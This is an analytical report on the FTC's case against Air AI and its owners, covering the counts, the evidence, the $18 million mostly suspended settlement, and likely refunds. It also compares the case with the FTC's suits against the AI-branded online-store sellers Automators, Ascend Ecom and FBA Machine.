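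O'Donnell wrote that the company was in "intense financial hardship" and had tried and failed to raise a large amount of outside capital. He said the owners had put all their personal money into the business, used up their credit and given up their apartment. He added that they had cut costs and were trying to make a profit so they could "take care of all outstanding refunds". One of their other ventures offered a way forward, he wrote, but for now "we are completely out of cash".

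According to the email, Air AI wanted to pay the refunds but could not. That may be true, and it is consistent with the FTC's later acceptance that the defendants could not pay the full judgment, but neither explains where the buyers' money had gone. The email also shows that O'Donnell knew refunds were outstanding and the company had no money for them.

Air AI then allegedly went on selling licences. The owners may have hoped that new sales would rescue the company and pay off the older customers, but each new sale could also lead to another refund claim. For example, a customer who bought a $25,000 licence in September 2024 with the usual buy-back clause could have demanded the money back in January 2025, from a company that one of its owners had just described as "not even close to profitable". One customer who was waiting for a refund told the FTC he worried that Air AI "would just be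 raising money from other people like me" to pay him.

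## The lawsuit and its four counts

The FTC sued Air AI, its five related companies and the three owners on 25 August 2025 in the federal court for Arizona. The commissioners had approved the complaint by three votes to none, according to the FTC's announcement. The case went to Judge Susan M. Brnovich, as Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Air Ai Technologies Incorporated et al* (2025) records. There are four counts:

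| Count | Law | Product | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Access Card and licence | False promises of substantial earnings |
| II | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Access Card and licence | Refund and buy-back guarantees that Air AI did not honour |
| III | Telemarketing Sales Rule | Access Card | Misrepresentations about performance, refunds and earnings |
| IV | Business Opportunity Rule | Licence | Missing disclosure papers, false claims about income and refunds, and failure to pay refunds that buyers had qualified for |

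One false statement can come under two counts. For example, a salesperson's lie to a licence buyer about income comes under both Count I and Count IV. The FTC had good reason to plead both, because only the rule violation gave it a quick way to get refunds.

### Counts I and II: earnings and refunds

In Count I, the FTC alleges that Air AI told buyers of both products they would achieve substantial earnings and that "in numerous instances" they did not. Under that wording, the FTC would not have had to prove that every buyer failed.

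In the heading of Count I, the FTC calls the earnings claims both false and unsubstantiated, and the two accusations require different evidence. To prove that a claim was false, the FTC would have to find out what buyers earned. Proving a lack of substantiation would probably have been easier, since the FTC could demand whatever records Air AI had relied on. But in the paragraphs under the heading, the FTC alleges only that buyers did not earn what Air AI had claimed they would.

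Count II treats the unpaid refund guarantees as deception. Air AI could have argued that it expected to pay refunds and later ran out of money, so it broke its contracts but may not have misled anyone at the time of sale. O'Donnell's email of August 2024, which blamed a failed attempt to raise capital, would have given this argument some support. The FTC could have replied that deception does not require intent, and that a reasonable buyer offered a "guarantee" assumes the seller can pay. The defence is much weaker for licences sold after the email, because by then one of the owners had written that the company had no cash.

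### Count III: misrepresentations by telephone

In Count III, the FTC relies on three prohibitions in the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which cover the performance or central characteristics of a product, the terms of a refund policy, and the risk or earnings potential of an investment opportunity.

The FTC expressly accuses Air AI of misrepresenting how well its products worked only in Count III. That count covers only the Access Card, which included the phone agent. It does not cover the licence, which depended on the same agent.

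The rule defines an investment opportunity as anything sold even partly on statements about past, present or future income, profit or appreciation, so an Access Card can count as one. A coaching course would meet the definition if the salesperson said that it would triple the buyer's income, but not if it were sold for its lessons alone.

The definition also matters when the customer makes the call. The rule generally exempts calls customers make in response to an advertisement, but the exemption does not apply to investment opportunities or to upselling, where the seller uses the call to sell something more. Air AI usually called people who had left their contact details, so the FTC needed this argument only for buyers who called the company themselves.

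### Why the licence came under a different rule

The FTC applies the Business Opportunity Rule to the licence by treating the thousand leads that allegedly came with it as a promise of customers. The Access Card offered coaching and software instead of leads. The FTC also alleges that Air AI invited licence buyers to enter a new business, reselling the phone agent, and charged them to do so.

The FTC could not simply put both products under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, because that rule exempts the sale of business opportunities covered by the Business Opportunity Rule. The exemption appears in the copy of the rule attached to the FTC's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026). These sellers must still obey some limits on how and when they call, such as the ban on calling people who have asked them to stop, but they are exempt from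 the prohibitions on misrepresentation that the FTC used in Count III. If the FTC had included licences in that count, Air AI could probably have had them removed.

The exemption makes it hard to escape both rules. If Air AI had persuaded the judge that a list of leads is not a promise of customers, the Business Opportunity Rule would no longer have covered the licences, so the exemption would not have applied either. The FTC could then have enforced the other rule, though it would have had to rewrite Count III to include the licences.

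Licence buyers have one advantage over Access Card buyers, because the Business Opportunity Rule makes it illegal for a seller to refuse a refund to someone who has met the conditions, whatever the seller intended when it made the promise. Air AI therefore could not have answered the refund charge in Count IV by arguing that it meant to pay but ran out of money. The Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids misrepresenting a refund policy but does not separately require the seller to honour it.

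Count IV also accuses Air AI of misrepresenting likely income and refund terms, and of failing to give buyers a disclosure document or an earnings claim statement. The charges about missing documents are the simplest in the case because they depend only on whether Air AI provided the documents on time, not on how well the software worked or how hard buyers tried to sell it. Leaving them out would break the rule even if every income claim were true.

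### Sales calls to businesses before and after May 2024

Many people who bought Access Cards already owned businesses, and the Telemarketing Sales Rule exempted most sales calls to businesses until 16 May 2024. This creates a difficulty for Count III that the FTC's complaint does not address.

The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) gives the history of this exemption. When the agency wrote the rule in 1995, it covered calls to businesses only if the caller was selling office or cleaning supplies, which were then by far the biggest source of trouble. In 2003 it considered adding internet and web services but decided not to, for fear of discouraging innovation. It continued to find small firms that had lost money to deceptive callers selling directory listings, web design and search engine services. The 2024 amendment extended the bans on misrepresentation to calls to businesses generally,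 but left those calls exempt from most other requirements, including the Do Not Call registry.

Air AI's alleged deception began in February 2023, about 15 months before the amendment took effect. Suppose the company made the same false claim about income to three people, who each bought an Access Card:

- A bakery owner who took the call in June 2024 had the rule's protection.
- A bakery owner who took the call in June 2023 probably did not, because Air AI was selling to a business.
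- An office worker who took the call in June 2023 and hoped to become a coach probably did, because she had no business yet.

The FTC says Access Card buyers were often either would-be coaches or owners of existing businesses. It does not say how many were in each group or how many bought before the amendment. The defendants could therefore have challenged part of Count III, but how large a part is unknown. If they had succeeded, the FTC would have had only Section 5 to rely on for those sales, and getting refunds would have taken much longer.

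Business groups had opposed the amendment. NFIB, a small-business lobby, and PACE, a trade group, argued that Congress wrote the Telemarketing Act to protect consumers, meaning individuals. The FTC answered that the Act never defines "consumer", although Congress had defined the word narrowly in a 1975 law on product warranties. The agency added that the passage ordering it to ban deceptive telemarketing does not use the word.

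Another group, the Revenue Based Finance Coalition, objected that the change was unnecessary because the FTC Act already forbade sellers to deceive businesses. It also argued that the amendment would undermine the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management*. The FTC replied that the decision concerned Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and did not limit its power to write telemarketing rules, and that the amendment would give it more ways to recover money for victims. I think the FTC has the stronger argument, because the amendment would give a deceived bakery owner a realistic chance of a refund at almost no cost to honest callers.

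The FTC has three years from a violation of the Telemarketing Sales Rule to seek redress under Section 19. Because it sued in August 2025, it could seek redress for sales going back to the first alleged ones in February 2023. If it had waited until March 2026, it would have been too late to do so for the earliest ones.

### How six companies and three owners became answerable together

The FTC alleges that the six companies were a "common enterprise", meaning that they operated as one business and each is liable for the conduct of the others. The allegation matters because a company is normally liable only for its own conduct. Under that rule, Air AI could have protected the proceeds of its licence sales by moving them to a sister company that had never spoken to a customer.

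The FTC points to common ownership, a shared address, shared staff and mixed funds. The address alone proves little, because unrelated firms could use the same co-working space. The details about staff are stronger evidence. One person listed as an Air AI contractor received payments from an Apex Scaling account and could make payments from an Apex 4 Kids account. Some of Apex 4 Kids' bank statements went to that person's home. Air AI and Apex Holdings shared at least a dozen contractors.

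The FTC alleges that the companies moved more than $23,631,000 between their accounts. One Air AI account sent nearly $14 million to accounts across the group and received money from four of the other companies. The total exceeds the roughly $19 million that buyers allegedly lost, but it does not measure sales or hidden profits. If Air AI sends $1 million to Apex Scaling, which sends it on to Onyx Capital, the same $1 million adds $2 million to the total. The transfers are better evidence that the companies did not keep their finances separate.

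The complaint gives less detail about what each company did for customers. The FTC uses almost the same sentence to accuse all six of advertising or selling the Access Card and licences, and it describes no particular sale by New Life Capital or Onyx Capital. This gap would not matter much if the FTC could prove a common enterprise.

The FTC also sued the owners personally. It alleges that each directed, had the authority to control, or took part in the sales. The evidence is strongest against Maddix and O'Donnell, who were principals of all six companies and could sign for all the companies' bank accounts. They were also the only principals of Apex Holdings, Apex 4 Kids and New Life Capital.

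In the complaint, the FTC calls Lancer a principal of Air AI and alleges that he had access to company credit cards at Air AI and Apex 4 Kids, but it does not quote him or describe any sales call he made. It does not attribute a particular sales claim to Maddix either. O'Donnell is the only owner it quotes by name.

The proposed order makes the three owners and six companies "jointly and severally" liable, so the FTC can pursue any one of them for the whole judgment, subject to the terms on which it agreed to suspend most of the debt. Lancer could owe as much as Maddix, even though the complaint contains much less evidence about Lancer's role.

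### How strong the evidence was

The best evidence in the FTC's complaint is Air AI's own words. The agency quotes the refund clauses in Air AI's contracts, reproduces slides from its marketing videos, and prints much of O'Donnell's email. Air AI would have found it hard to deny making these statements. The bank records are also solid evidence of the links between the companies.

The FTC offers less evidence about buyers as a group. It alleges that most made no money, but does not say how many people bought, earned anything or asked for a refund. It alleges "on information and belief" that most licence holders could not resell their licences, meaning that it believes this but does not claim direct knowledge. The customers in its examples are unnamed, and the FTC chose which accounts to include. These accounts are consistent with one another, but they cannot show how common each problem was.

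A complaint does not have to prove the case, and the FTC soon obtained better evidence. According to the proposed order, the defendants' lawyers gave the FTC bank and payment records, sales and refund logs, and contract templates on 24 September 2025. The logs could have shown how many customers asked for a refund and how many received one. The proposed order does not give these numbers, so outsiders still cannot tell whether "very rarely" means one refund in ten or one in a hundred.

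The FTC also points to at least four private lawsuits over Air AI's sales in 2024. The defendants defaulted in at least three of them, which usually means they failed to respond or defend the case. The complaint does not name the people who sued or give the amounts they sought.

Defaults are weak evidence that the accusations were true, because a court can rule for the person suing without a trial of the facts. Air AI may have had no defence or been unable to pay lawyers, and O'Donnell's email fits either explanation. The lawsuits are better evidence that the owners knew customers were accusing them of deception while the company went on selling.

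If the private suits alleged fraud or misrepresentation, Air AI should have listed them on a disclosure document for anyone who bought a licence after the suits began. Air AI allegedly never provided that document.

### How much a single buyer could lose

The FTC's press release cites losses of up to $250,000, but its complaint puts the largest losses at $100,000. The complaint says in one place that Air AI charged some consumers "hundreds of thousands" of dollars, but the highest price it gives for any product is $100,000. A person who bought the most expensive licence and the most expensive Access Card would have paid $130,000. Several licences, loan interest or spending on advertising could account for the other $120,000, but the FTC does not describe a buyer who lost $250,000.

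The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's Case Against Air AI Highlights Ongoing Enforcement Trend*, published the day after the lawsuit, instead describes $250,000 as the amount that Air AI promised small businesses they could earn. The complaint does not contain that promise either. Its examples of advertised income include $300,000 in a first month and $450,000 in thirty days. The $100,000 figure is safer to use because it at least matches a price in the complaint.

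### From the first motion to the settlement talks

On the day it sued, the FTC asked the judge for a temporary restraining order, which would stop the alleged conduct for a short time. It also asked her to make the defendants explain why she should not issue a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of a case. *Plaintiff's Noticed Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order and Other Equitable Relief* (2025) also sought the company's business records and limited expedited discovery, which would make the parties hand over some evidence sooner than usual.

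The two-page motion does not mention an asset freeze, which would stop the defendants from moving or spending their money. Its request for "other equitable relief" is broad enough to include one, but the only examples it gives are discovery and business records. The FTC may have seen little point in a freeze if it believed O'Donnell's statement a year earlier that the owners had spent all their money. The motion was also "noticed," meaning the defendants would learn of it before the judge ruled, and a freeze works best when defendants do not know it is coming.

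It is unclear whether Judge Brnovich granted the restraining order. The FTC's *Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026) explains how the case reached a settlement but does not mention a ruling on the earlier request. By late September, the FTC had received many of the company's records, either through a court order or by agreement.

Maddix and O'Donnell signed sworn financial statements on 10 September, 16 days after the FTC sued. O'Donnell signed statements for all six companies on 19 September, and Lancer signed his own two days later. The defendants may already have been telling the FTC that they could not pay, but a court order could also have required the statements.

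In December, FTC lawyers obtained sworn testimony from all three owners. Lancer testified on 10 December for himself, Air AI and Apex Holdings. His testimony for Apex Holdings suggests that he knew more about the group than the complaint shows, since the FTC had named only Maddix and O'Donnell as principals of that company. On 18 December, O'Donnell testified for himself and the other four companies, and Maddix testified for himself. The FTC later agreed to suspend most of the judgment on the condition that this testimony and the financial statements were true.

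Lawyers from Venable in New York and Quarles & Brady in Phoenix represented the defendants. It is unclear whether the defendants filed an answer disputing particular allegations. In the proposed order, they neither admit nor deny the allegations, except for the facts needed to establish the court's jurisdiction.

On 5 February 2026 the two sides told Judge Brnovich that the defendants had signed a proposed settlement and asked her to pause the case while the commissioners considered it. Five days later she postponed all deadlines, according to the FTC's motion. The case had not reached trial, so no court had decided whether the allegations in the four counts were true.

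## What the settlement forbids and what it makes the defendants pay

On 31 March 2026 Judge Brnovich entered the settlement as a stipulated order (one whose terms both sides have agreed to), which made the ban and the $18 million judgment binding. The defendants have to pay $50,000 of that, which works out at about $83 for a buyer who lost $30,000.

### From the defendants' signatures to the judge's

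The two sides had asked for the pause in February because FTC staff can only recommend a settlement, and a majority of the participating commissioners must approve it. According to the FTC's later motion, the judge told them to file the agreement promptly once the commissioners approved it. The commissioners voted two to none in favour. On 24 March the FTC filed the proposed order with the defendants' consent and announced the settlement.

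The date of the judge's decision comes from the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026), a list of the agency's court cases as of 30 June. That date conflicts with the FTC's web page for the case, which still gave the status as "Pending" in May, and with Tech Jack Solutions' *FTC Bans Air AI Technologies Owners and Levies $18M Judgment* (2026), which dated the final settlement to 13 April.

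The status report is the best evidence of the three, though it has at least one error. It dates the complaint to 25 September 2025, which is a month late and two weeks after an injunction in the same case. The 31 March date has no such problem, and a judge could plausibly approve an unopposed motion in a week. Tech Jack Solutions also reported a separate FTC settlement with Publishing.com on 13 April, so it may have given both settlements that date by mistake.

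According to the status report, the court entered a preliminary injunction on 11 September 2025, 17 days after the FTC sued. All the defendants had agreed to it, so the FTC did not have to win a contested hearing. Maddix and O'Donnell had signed their financial statements the day before the injunction, which suggests that the statements were part of the same agreement.

On 31 December the defendants filed an answer with affirmative defences, which are reasons a defendant should not be liable even if the other side's facts are right. Five weeks later, they told the judge they had signed a settlement.

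### The four prohibitions

In its announcement, the FTC lists four things that the defendants may not do:

1. Sell or market any business opportunity.
2. Make misrepresentations while telemarketing, or break the Telemarketing Sales Rule in any other way.
3. Make false claims while selling any goods or services.
4. Make earnings claims without adequate substantiation or disclosure.

Only the first bars the defendants from a business that other people may lawfully run. In the earlier example, Dana, the retired teacher, was offered the right to resell appointment-booking software to dentists. A seller who gave her every document a week early and told the truth about all 80 earlier buyers would comply with the Business Opportunity Rule, but one of Air AI's owners would violate a court order by making her the same offer in the same honest way.

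The ban also makes a violation easier to prove, because the FTC only has to show that a defendant sold or marketed a business opportunity. To win its original case, it would have needed evidence of what Air AI promised and how buyers fared.

The second and third prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. Julia Solomon Ensor, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told CFO Dive that the message of the settlement was that companies advertising AI products must follow truth-in-advertising principles "just like everyone else". Her description fits these two clauses. But if the defendants violate them, the FTC can go straight back to the court that issued the order.

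For some products, the fourth prohibition may go further than existing law. No FTC rule specifically requires a coaching company to give buyers disclosures about its income claims, and the January 2025 proposal to make such companies show their evidence on request has stalled. The order's reference to "disclosure" may therefore require of Air AI's owners part of what the FTC wanted to require of all coaching companies.

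Tech Jack Solutions interprets the order's requirement for adequate substantiation as ruling out hopeful projections and hand-picked success stories. On that reading, much of Air AI's old marketing would now breach the order. The claim that ten phone agents would bring in $10,000 a year was a projection. The account of a licence holder who made $450,000 in 30 days was a success story, and a new buyer would need to know how many others had done as well.

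### What the owners may still sell

The reach of the ban depends on what counts as a business opportunity. Neither the FTC's announcement nor Digital Policy Alert's summary of the order, *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026), defines the term. The natural starting point is the Business Opportunity Rule, which covers an offer only if the seller promises customers, outlets, locations or a buy-back.

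That definition would leave a large gap, because the FTC did not apply it to the Access Card. If the ban covers only what the Rule covers, the owners could sell another $30,000 coaching bundle, as long as they told the truth about it and had evidence for any income claim. A broader definition in the order would close the gap.

The table applies the Rule's definition and the other three prohibitions to some things an Air AI owner might try next.

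| Possible business | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A phone agent, charged by the minute, for a plumber who wants his calls answered | Allowed, if the claims about the agent are true |
| A licence to resell the agent, with a list of leads | Banned, even with honest claims and full disclosure documents |
| A licence to resell the agent, with no promise of customers | Probably allowed, but one salesperson's remark about supplying leads could turn it into a business opportunity |
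| A $20,000 course on how to start a marketing agency | Allowed, if the seller has evidence for any income claim and makes adequate disclosures |
| Office furniture, sold by telephone | Allowed, if the callers obey the Telemarketing Sales Rule |

The first row matters because some of Air AI's customers had wanted only what it describes. Voice agents have improved so much since 2023 that a company could now run an honest business supplying them, and the order allows the defendants to do so.

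It is less clear whether the Air AI ban covers working behind the scenes for another seller. In a settlement with two companies behind Click Profit and one of their owners, the FTC (2025) used a ban that also covers "assisting others" in advertising or selling a business opportunity, so a defendant could not write advertisements for a friend's vending-machine scheme. The FTC's summary of the Air AI ban mentions selling and marketing, which would probably cover the advertisements too, but not less direct help such as lending the friend an office.

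### Twenty years of reports

According to Digital Policy Alert, the defendants must keep business records and submit sworn compliance reports for 20 years, until 2046. The court also keeps its authority over the case, so the FTC can return to court without filing a new lawsuit.

Courts can still enforce such an order after more than a decade. In May 2015, the payment processor Cliq, then called Cardflex, and two executives agreed to an injunction that limited the kinds of business for which they could process payments. The FTC accused them of violating it in December 2025. According to the FTC's status report, the court held them in contempt in May 2026 and imposed $6.5 million in compensatory relief.

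Because of the order, Air AI's owners could be in contempt of court if they lie in an online advertisement for a coaching course. The Cliq case suggests that a court can then award a good deal of money, whereas without the order the same lie might lead to little more than an instruction to stop.

The reports are a limited safeguard because the defendants write them, and anyone secretly selling business opportunities would be unlikely to tell the FTC. Swearing to a false report would add to the defendants' legal trouble if the FTC found out, but the agency would probably still need a tip or a run of complaints from new buyers to discover the sales.

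The settlement includes a common clause in which the defendants neither admit nor deny the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment*, from another business opportunity case, has a similar clause. It lets a defendant settle without making an admission that others could use in their own lawsuits. An Air AI customer who sued privately could not simply cite the settlement as proof of deception.

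### How the suspended judgment works

The $18 million was meant for buyers, although CFO Dive called it a fine, which is a punishment and normally goes to the government. In its status report, the FTC lists the case among its suits for injunctions and consumer redress, separately from its suits for civil penalties. The sum is also close to the roughly $19 million that buyers allegedly lost. Refunds Air AI had already paid may explain the difference, though the FTC has not said so.

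Digital Policy Alert reports that the defendants had 60 days to pay the $50,000. If the 60 days ran from the judge's decision, they ended on 30 May 2026. The FTC's status reports generally omit events after a judgment, so the lack of an entry on the payment is not evidence that the defendants missed the deadline.

The remaining $17.95 million is a suspended judgment, which the defendants do not have to pay as long as their sworn financial disclosures are accurate and complete. When the FTC settled with the sellers of FBA Machine, another business opportunity, it said the full judgment would be payable immediately if those defendants had lied about their finances.

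If a defendant in a case like this left a $300,000 investment account off his financial statement and an FTC lawyer found it two years later, the FTC could ask the court to end the suspension of the judgment. If the court agreed, he would owe $17.95 million, about 60 times what he hid. He could not pay that much, but the FTC could take the account and pursue whatever he earned or owned afterwards.

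Now suppose his statement was true, and three years later he sells a new company for $5 million. Under the terms Digital Policy Alert describes, he would keep the money and Air AI's buyers would get nothing more, because the suspension depends on whether he told the truth about his finances when he settled.

So whether buyers benefit from the suspended $17.95 million depends almost entirely on whether somebody lied or left something out. The FTC could check this fairly well because it had the companies' bank records and the owners' sworn testimony. It has not published what it learned about where the buyers' money went.

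### What a buyer could get back

The sum of $50,000 is 0.28% of $18 million, or one dollar for every $360. If the FTC divided it in proportion to losses, and those losses came to $18 million, buyers would receive the following amounts before any costs:

| What the buyer lost | Share of the $50,000 |
|---|---|
| $9,800, the cheapest licence | $27 |
| $15,000, the cheapest Access Card | $42 |
| $30,000, the most expensive Access Card | $83 |
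| $50,000, the licence in the customer petition | $139 |
| $100,000, the most expensive licence | $278 |

Using the alleged loss of $19 million instead would reduce the $83 to about $79. Someone who had borrowed $15,000 at the top rate of 24.99% would get enough to cover about the first four days' interest. Neither the FTC's announcement nor Digital Policy Alert's summary mentions any relief from such loans, so buyers presumably still owe the lenders.

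The shares would be larger if fewer people qualified. If the FTC could identify only buyers whose losses totalled $6 million, the person who lost $30,000 would receive $250. According to the FTC's report on refunds in 2024, its staff decide who is eligible and how to calculate the payments when a court order does not set the refund terms. The staff may also search consumer complaints for possible recipients, and in one case that year complaints were their main source. Searching complaints should be less necessary here, because Air AI's lawyers handed over its sales and refund logs.

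Cheques for $42 would be small, but the FTC has shared out a smaller fund than this one. Sutton (2026) reported for Top Class Actions that the agency sent 578 cheques, averaging about $70 and totalling a little over $40,700, to customers of Golden Sunrise, a supplement company accused of selling false cures for COVID-19 and cancer. Some people never cash their FTC refunds. In the 2024 case that relied on complaints, nearly 70% of eligible people had cashed theirs by the end of the year.

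As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced any refunds to Air AI's buyers.

Buyers were not parties to the FTC's lawsuit, so the settlement should not prevent them from suing Air AI. But a buyer who wins a judgment would still have to collect it from defendants who persuaded the FTC that they could not pay.

### Whether the ban makes up for the missing money

The ban could easily be worth more than the $50,000 to people who might otherwise have bought from these owners. If it stops them from selling 40 more licences at $25,000 each, it saves buyers $1 million, or 20 times the payment. Tech Jack Solutions calls the restrictions on conduct the "durable terms" of the settlement and points out that they apply to the owners personally, so the owners cannot escape them by forming a new company. That matters in this case because the FTC had already counted six companies.

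The ban does not help people who have already paid. The entire settlement payment would be enough to refund only the one licence described in the customer petition. Buyers may understandably feel that the defendants are getting away with it.

If the FTC had refused to suspend the judgment, it would have had a claim on the owners' future income, as with an ordinary debt. If each of the three had paid $1,000 a month for ten years, the FTC would have collected $360,000. The buyer who lost $30,000 would eventually have received $600, still only 2% of the loss, instead of $83.

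The FTC would probably have had to win the case to get it, because the defendants had little reason to agree to a debt they could never pay off. They had filed defences, and some of the claims about telephone sales before May 2024 were open to challenge. The agency's lawyers would have spent their time pursuing three people who said they had no money. The FTC's choice looks reasonable if the financial statements are true.

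The effect on other sellers is more troubling. Air AI allegedly cost its buyers $19 million and its owners settled for $50,000, which might tempt someone thinking of starting a similar scheme. Those figures make the scheme look more profitable than it was, because the owners could not have kept the difference if they told the truth about their finances. A seller who had saved the money would have had to hand over much more of it. But a seller who spends everything on advertising, salaries and a comfortable life before the FTC acts has already benefited from the money and has very little left to lose.

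An earlier lawsuit would have helped buyers more than a tougher settlement. The FTC can move quickly once it sues. In July 2025 it sued Accelerated Debt Settlement in the same federal court in Arizona, and the court issued a restraining order that day, before hearing from the defendants. Moving that fast against Air AI in August 2025 might have saved little money, because O'Donnell had told customers a year earlier that the company was out of cash. A lawsuit in the summer of 2024, when the Better Business Bureau was already asking about missing refunds, could at least have protected the people who bought licences after that. The FTC has not said how many there were or how much they paid.

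## Online stores said to be run by AI: Automators, Ascend Ecom and FBA Machine

Between August 2023 and September 2024, the FTC sued three groups of companies that sold online stores and offered to run them for the buyers. All three said that artificial intelligence would help make the stores profitable. Buyers allegedly lost more than $62 million in total. The sales methods were much like Air AI's, but in these cases the courts froze the sellers' money well before the settlements, and in at least one the FTC collected far more than $50,000.

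### How a store was supposed to make money

The buyer put up the money, and the seller promised to choose products, fill orders and deal with customers. Many of the stores relied on dropshipping, in which a store sells goods it does not hold. For example, a customer might order a lamp from the store on Amazon for $30. The seller's staff would buy the same lamp from another retailer for $24 and have it sent straight to the customer. After a $4.50 Amazon fee, the store would make $1.50. The buyer would give the seller 35% of that and keep about 98 cents. A buyer who paid $35,000 for the store would need to sell nearly 36,000 lamps to earn that money back.

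AI could plausibly help a little with this, since software can compare prices at many shops faster than a person, but it could not do much about the thin margins.

### Automators

Roman Cresto, John Cresto and Andrew Chapman began selling online stores in February 2020 through Empire Ecommerce. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2023), buyers typically paid $10,000 to $125,000 upfront and another $15,000 to $80,000 for working capital. Empire claimed on its website that it used "AI machine-learning" to increase revenue and margins. It told buyers to expect monthly profits of 8% to 20% of sales.

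Amazon allegedly suspended most of the stores within months. It allows dropshipping only if the customer can see that the store, not the other retailer, is the seller, and Empire's stores routinely broke that rule. By June 2022, fewer than one in ten of the stores were active and making sales. A suspension also froze the store's earnings, while the buyer still owed the credit card company for the stock.

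The FTC alleges that virtually no buyers earned the advertised income and that most lost their whole investment. Several former employees told the agency that Empire's profit projections were completely made up. The Air AI complaint contains no evidence as strong about how that company arrived at its figures. The FTC also describes a paid promoter who boasted of his income on social media although his own store was unprofitable and Amazon had suspended it. He allegedly earned over $1.5 million for referring more than 60 clients, or roughly $25,000 per client.

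The Crestos sold Empire in November 2022 for $100,000, in a deal that excluded the company's cash. Two months later they and Chapman started again as Automators AI, charging $35,000 to $65,000 for a store and about $5,000 for coaching. They now said they used AI to find top-selling products, and they offered to teach buyers to write customer service scripts with ChatGPT. This last part of the pitch may well have been true, since ChatGPT can write such scripts, but a good script does not make a store profitable. None of the FTC's eight counts concerns AI itself.

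### Ascend Ecom

Automators also took commissions for referring buyers to other companies that ran stores. The latest of these partners appeared to be Ascend Ecom, which the FTC sued a year later.

William Basta and Jeremy Leung had been selling stores under the Ascend name and several others since 2021. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) against them gives the usual price as $30,000 to $80,000, and the FTC noted when it announced the case that buyers had to spend tens of thousands more. Ascend allegedly added AI to its pitch only in about 2023, after two years of selling the same kind of store without it.

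Ascend Ecom said it had its own AI tools for identifying top-selling products, according to Newsio's *Promises of passive income on Amazon led to death threats* (2024). It also offered to buy the store back if the buyer did not recover the investment. RetailWire's *FTC's Operation AI Comply Accuses Ascend Ecom of Misleading Users* (2024) quotes another promise, a "five-figure monthly income" within two years. Most buyers allegedly never made a profit, and the FTC puts their losses at $25 million or more.

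Ascend's lawyer told reporters he was investigating whether a competitor was behind some of the allegations. A competitor could have encouraged people to complain, but that would not explain the bank records. The FTC traced at least 16 accounts at three banks and alleges that Basta and Leung used most of the buyers' money to enrich themselves.

### FBA Machine

Bratislav Rozenfeld, who also called himself Steven, sold online stores from 2021 as Passive Scaling and from June 2023 as FBA Machine. Passive Scaling typically charged between $30,000 and $500,000. FBA Machine charged $35,000, plus $99 a month for software, and advised buyers to have at least $40,000 more for stock. Only a small part of the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) against Rozenfeld concerns AI. FBA Machine said it used AI software and an AI tool for adjusting prices,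 but the FTC does not describe how either worked.

The complaint gives much better information on what happened to buyers. Of 461 Passive Scaling clients with Amazon stores, about 76% had total sales of $60,000 or less before costs, and about 14% sold nothing. Salespeople showed buyers one forecast in which a store owner made about $68,600, or 11%, on first-year sales of $621,000. At that rate, an owner would make $6,600 on $60,000 in sales, less than a quarter of the lowest fee.

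FBA Machine's own clients did worse, with about 86% selling $15,000 or less. But there were only 42 of them, and none had been with the company for more than about nine months by March 2024, when the figures end. The FTC gives no comparable numbers for Air AI.

Passive Scaling promised a refund to buyers who had not recovered their fee within 18 months. In October 2023 it told clients that it was pausing all refunds for 120 days because it had received too many requests. It planned to fund the refunds from its current clients' monthly profits. O'Donnell told Air AI's customers much the same thing ten months later. Passive Scaling's plan had the same weakness, because its current clients were allegedly not making much profit either.

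### The rules the FTC used

In each case the FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the Business Opportunity Rule and the Consumer Review Fairness Act, a 2016 law against standard contracts that stop customers from posting honest reviews.

The Business Opportunity Rule applies more easily to these sales than to Air AI's. It covers sellers who promise to provide outlets, including internet outlets, and an Amazon store is plainly an internet outlet. The FTC therefore did not have to argue that a list of leads amounted to a promise of customers.

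The FTC cited the law on reviews because all three sellers allegedly tried to silence unhappy buyers. Passive Scaling told one client that her contract carried a fine of "upwards of 25000" for harming its reputation, and asked her to withdraw a complaint. In the FBA Machine case, the FTC separately charged that such threats were unfair under Section 5. Violating the review law counts as violating an FTC rule, which gives the agency another quick route to refunds under Section 19. The FTC did not accuse Air AI of violating the review law.

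### Freezing the money and appointing a receiver

Buyers' refunds depend on how much money the defendants have left when the case ends, often many months after it begins. An asset freeze protects that money by requiring banks to block the defendants' accounts. In all three cases, the FTC filed its complaint under seal, presumably to avoid warning the defendants.

The FTC sued in the Automators case on 8 August 2023. Three days later, a judge granted its request for a freeze without first hearing from the defendants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Ex Parte Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2023). The judge also appointed a temporary receiver.

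A receiver is an outsider who takes control of a company's property and answers to the court. Owners who stay in charge can destroy records or let assets disappear. The FTC had reason to worry about this with Automators because Empire's files and email history went missing when the Crestos were selling it, and the Crestos allegedly told employees that they were responsible for the deletion.

The FTC settled with the Automators defendants in February 2024. Under the settlement, the receiver could take over accounts and premises, manage staff, cancel contracts, demand documents and sue people who had received the companies' money. The receiver then had to sell what it had collected, deduct its costs and pay the rest to the FTC.

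A company with $2 million in the bank that spends $60,000 a week would have about $440,000 left if it settled after six months without a freeze. If a court froze the money at once and the receiver charged $300,000, buyers would have $1.7 million to share. But the receiver's fees come out of the company's assets, so appointing one makes little sense when the company is nearly broke. At Air AI, a receiver could easily have cost more than the $50,000 the defendants paid.

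Courts froze assets and appointed receivers in all three cases. In the Ascend case, a preliminary injunction froze the defendants' assets and appointed Stephen Donell as receiver. In the FBA Machine case, the court's first restraining order froze Rozenfeld's money, and a receiver also took control of the companies, as the FTC's case page shows.

### What the defendants handed over

The $21,765,902.65 judgment and the order from the Southern District of California are both from the Automators case. The table lists that case alongside Ascend Ecom and FBA Machine.

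| | Automators | Ascend Ecom | FBA Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court | Southern District of California | Central District of California | New Jersey |
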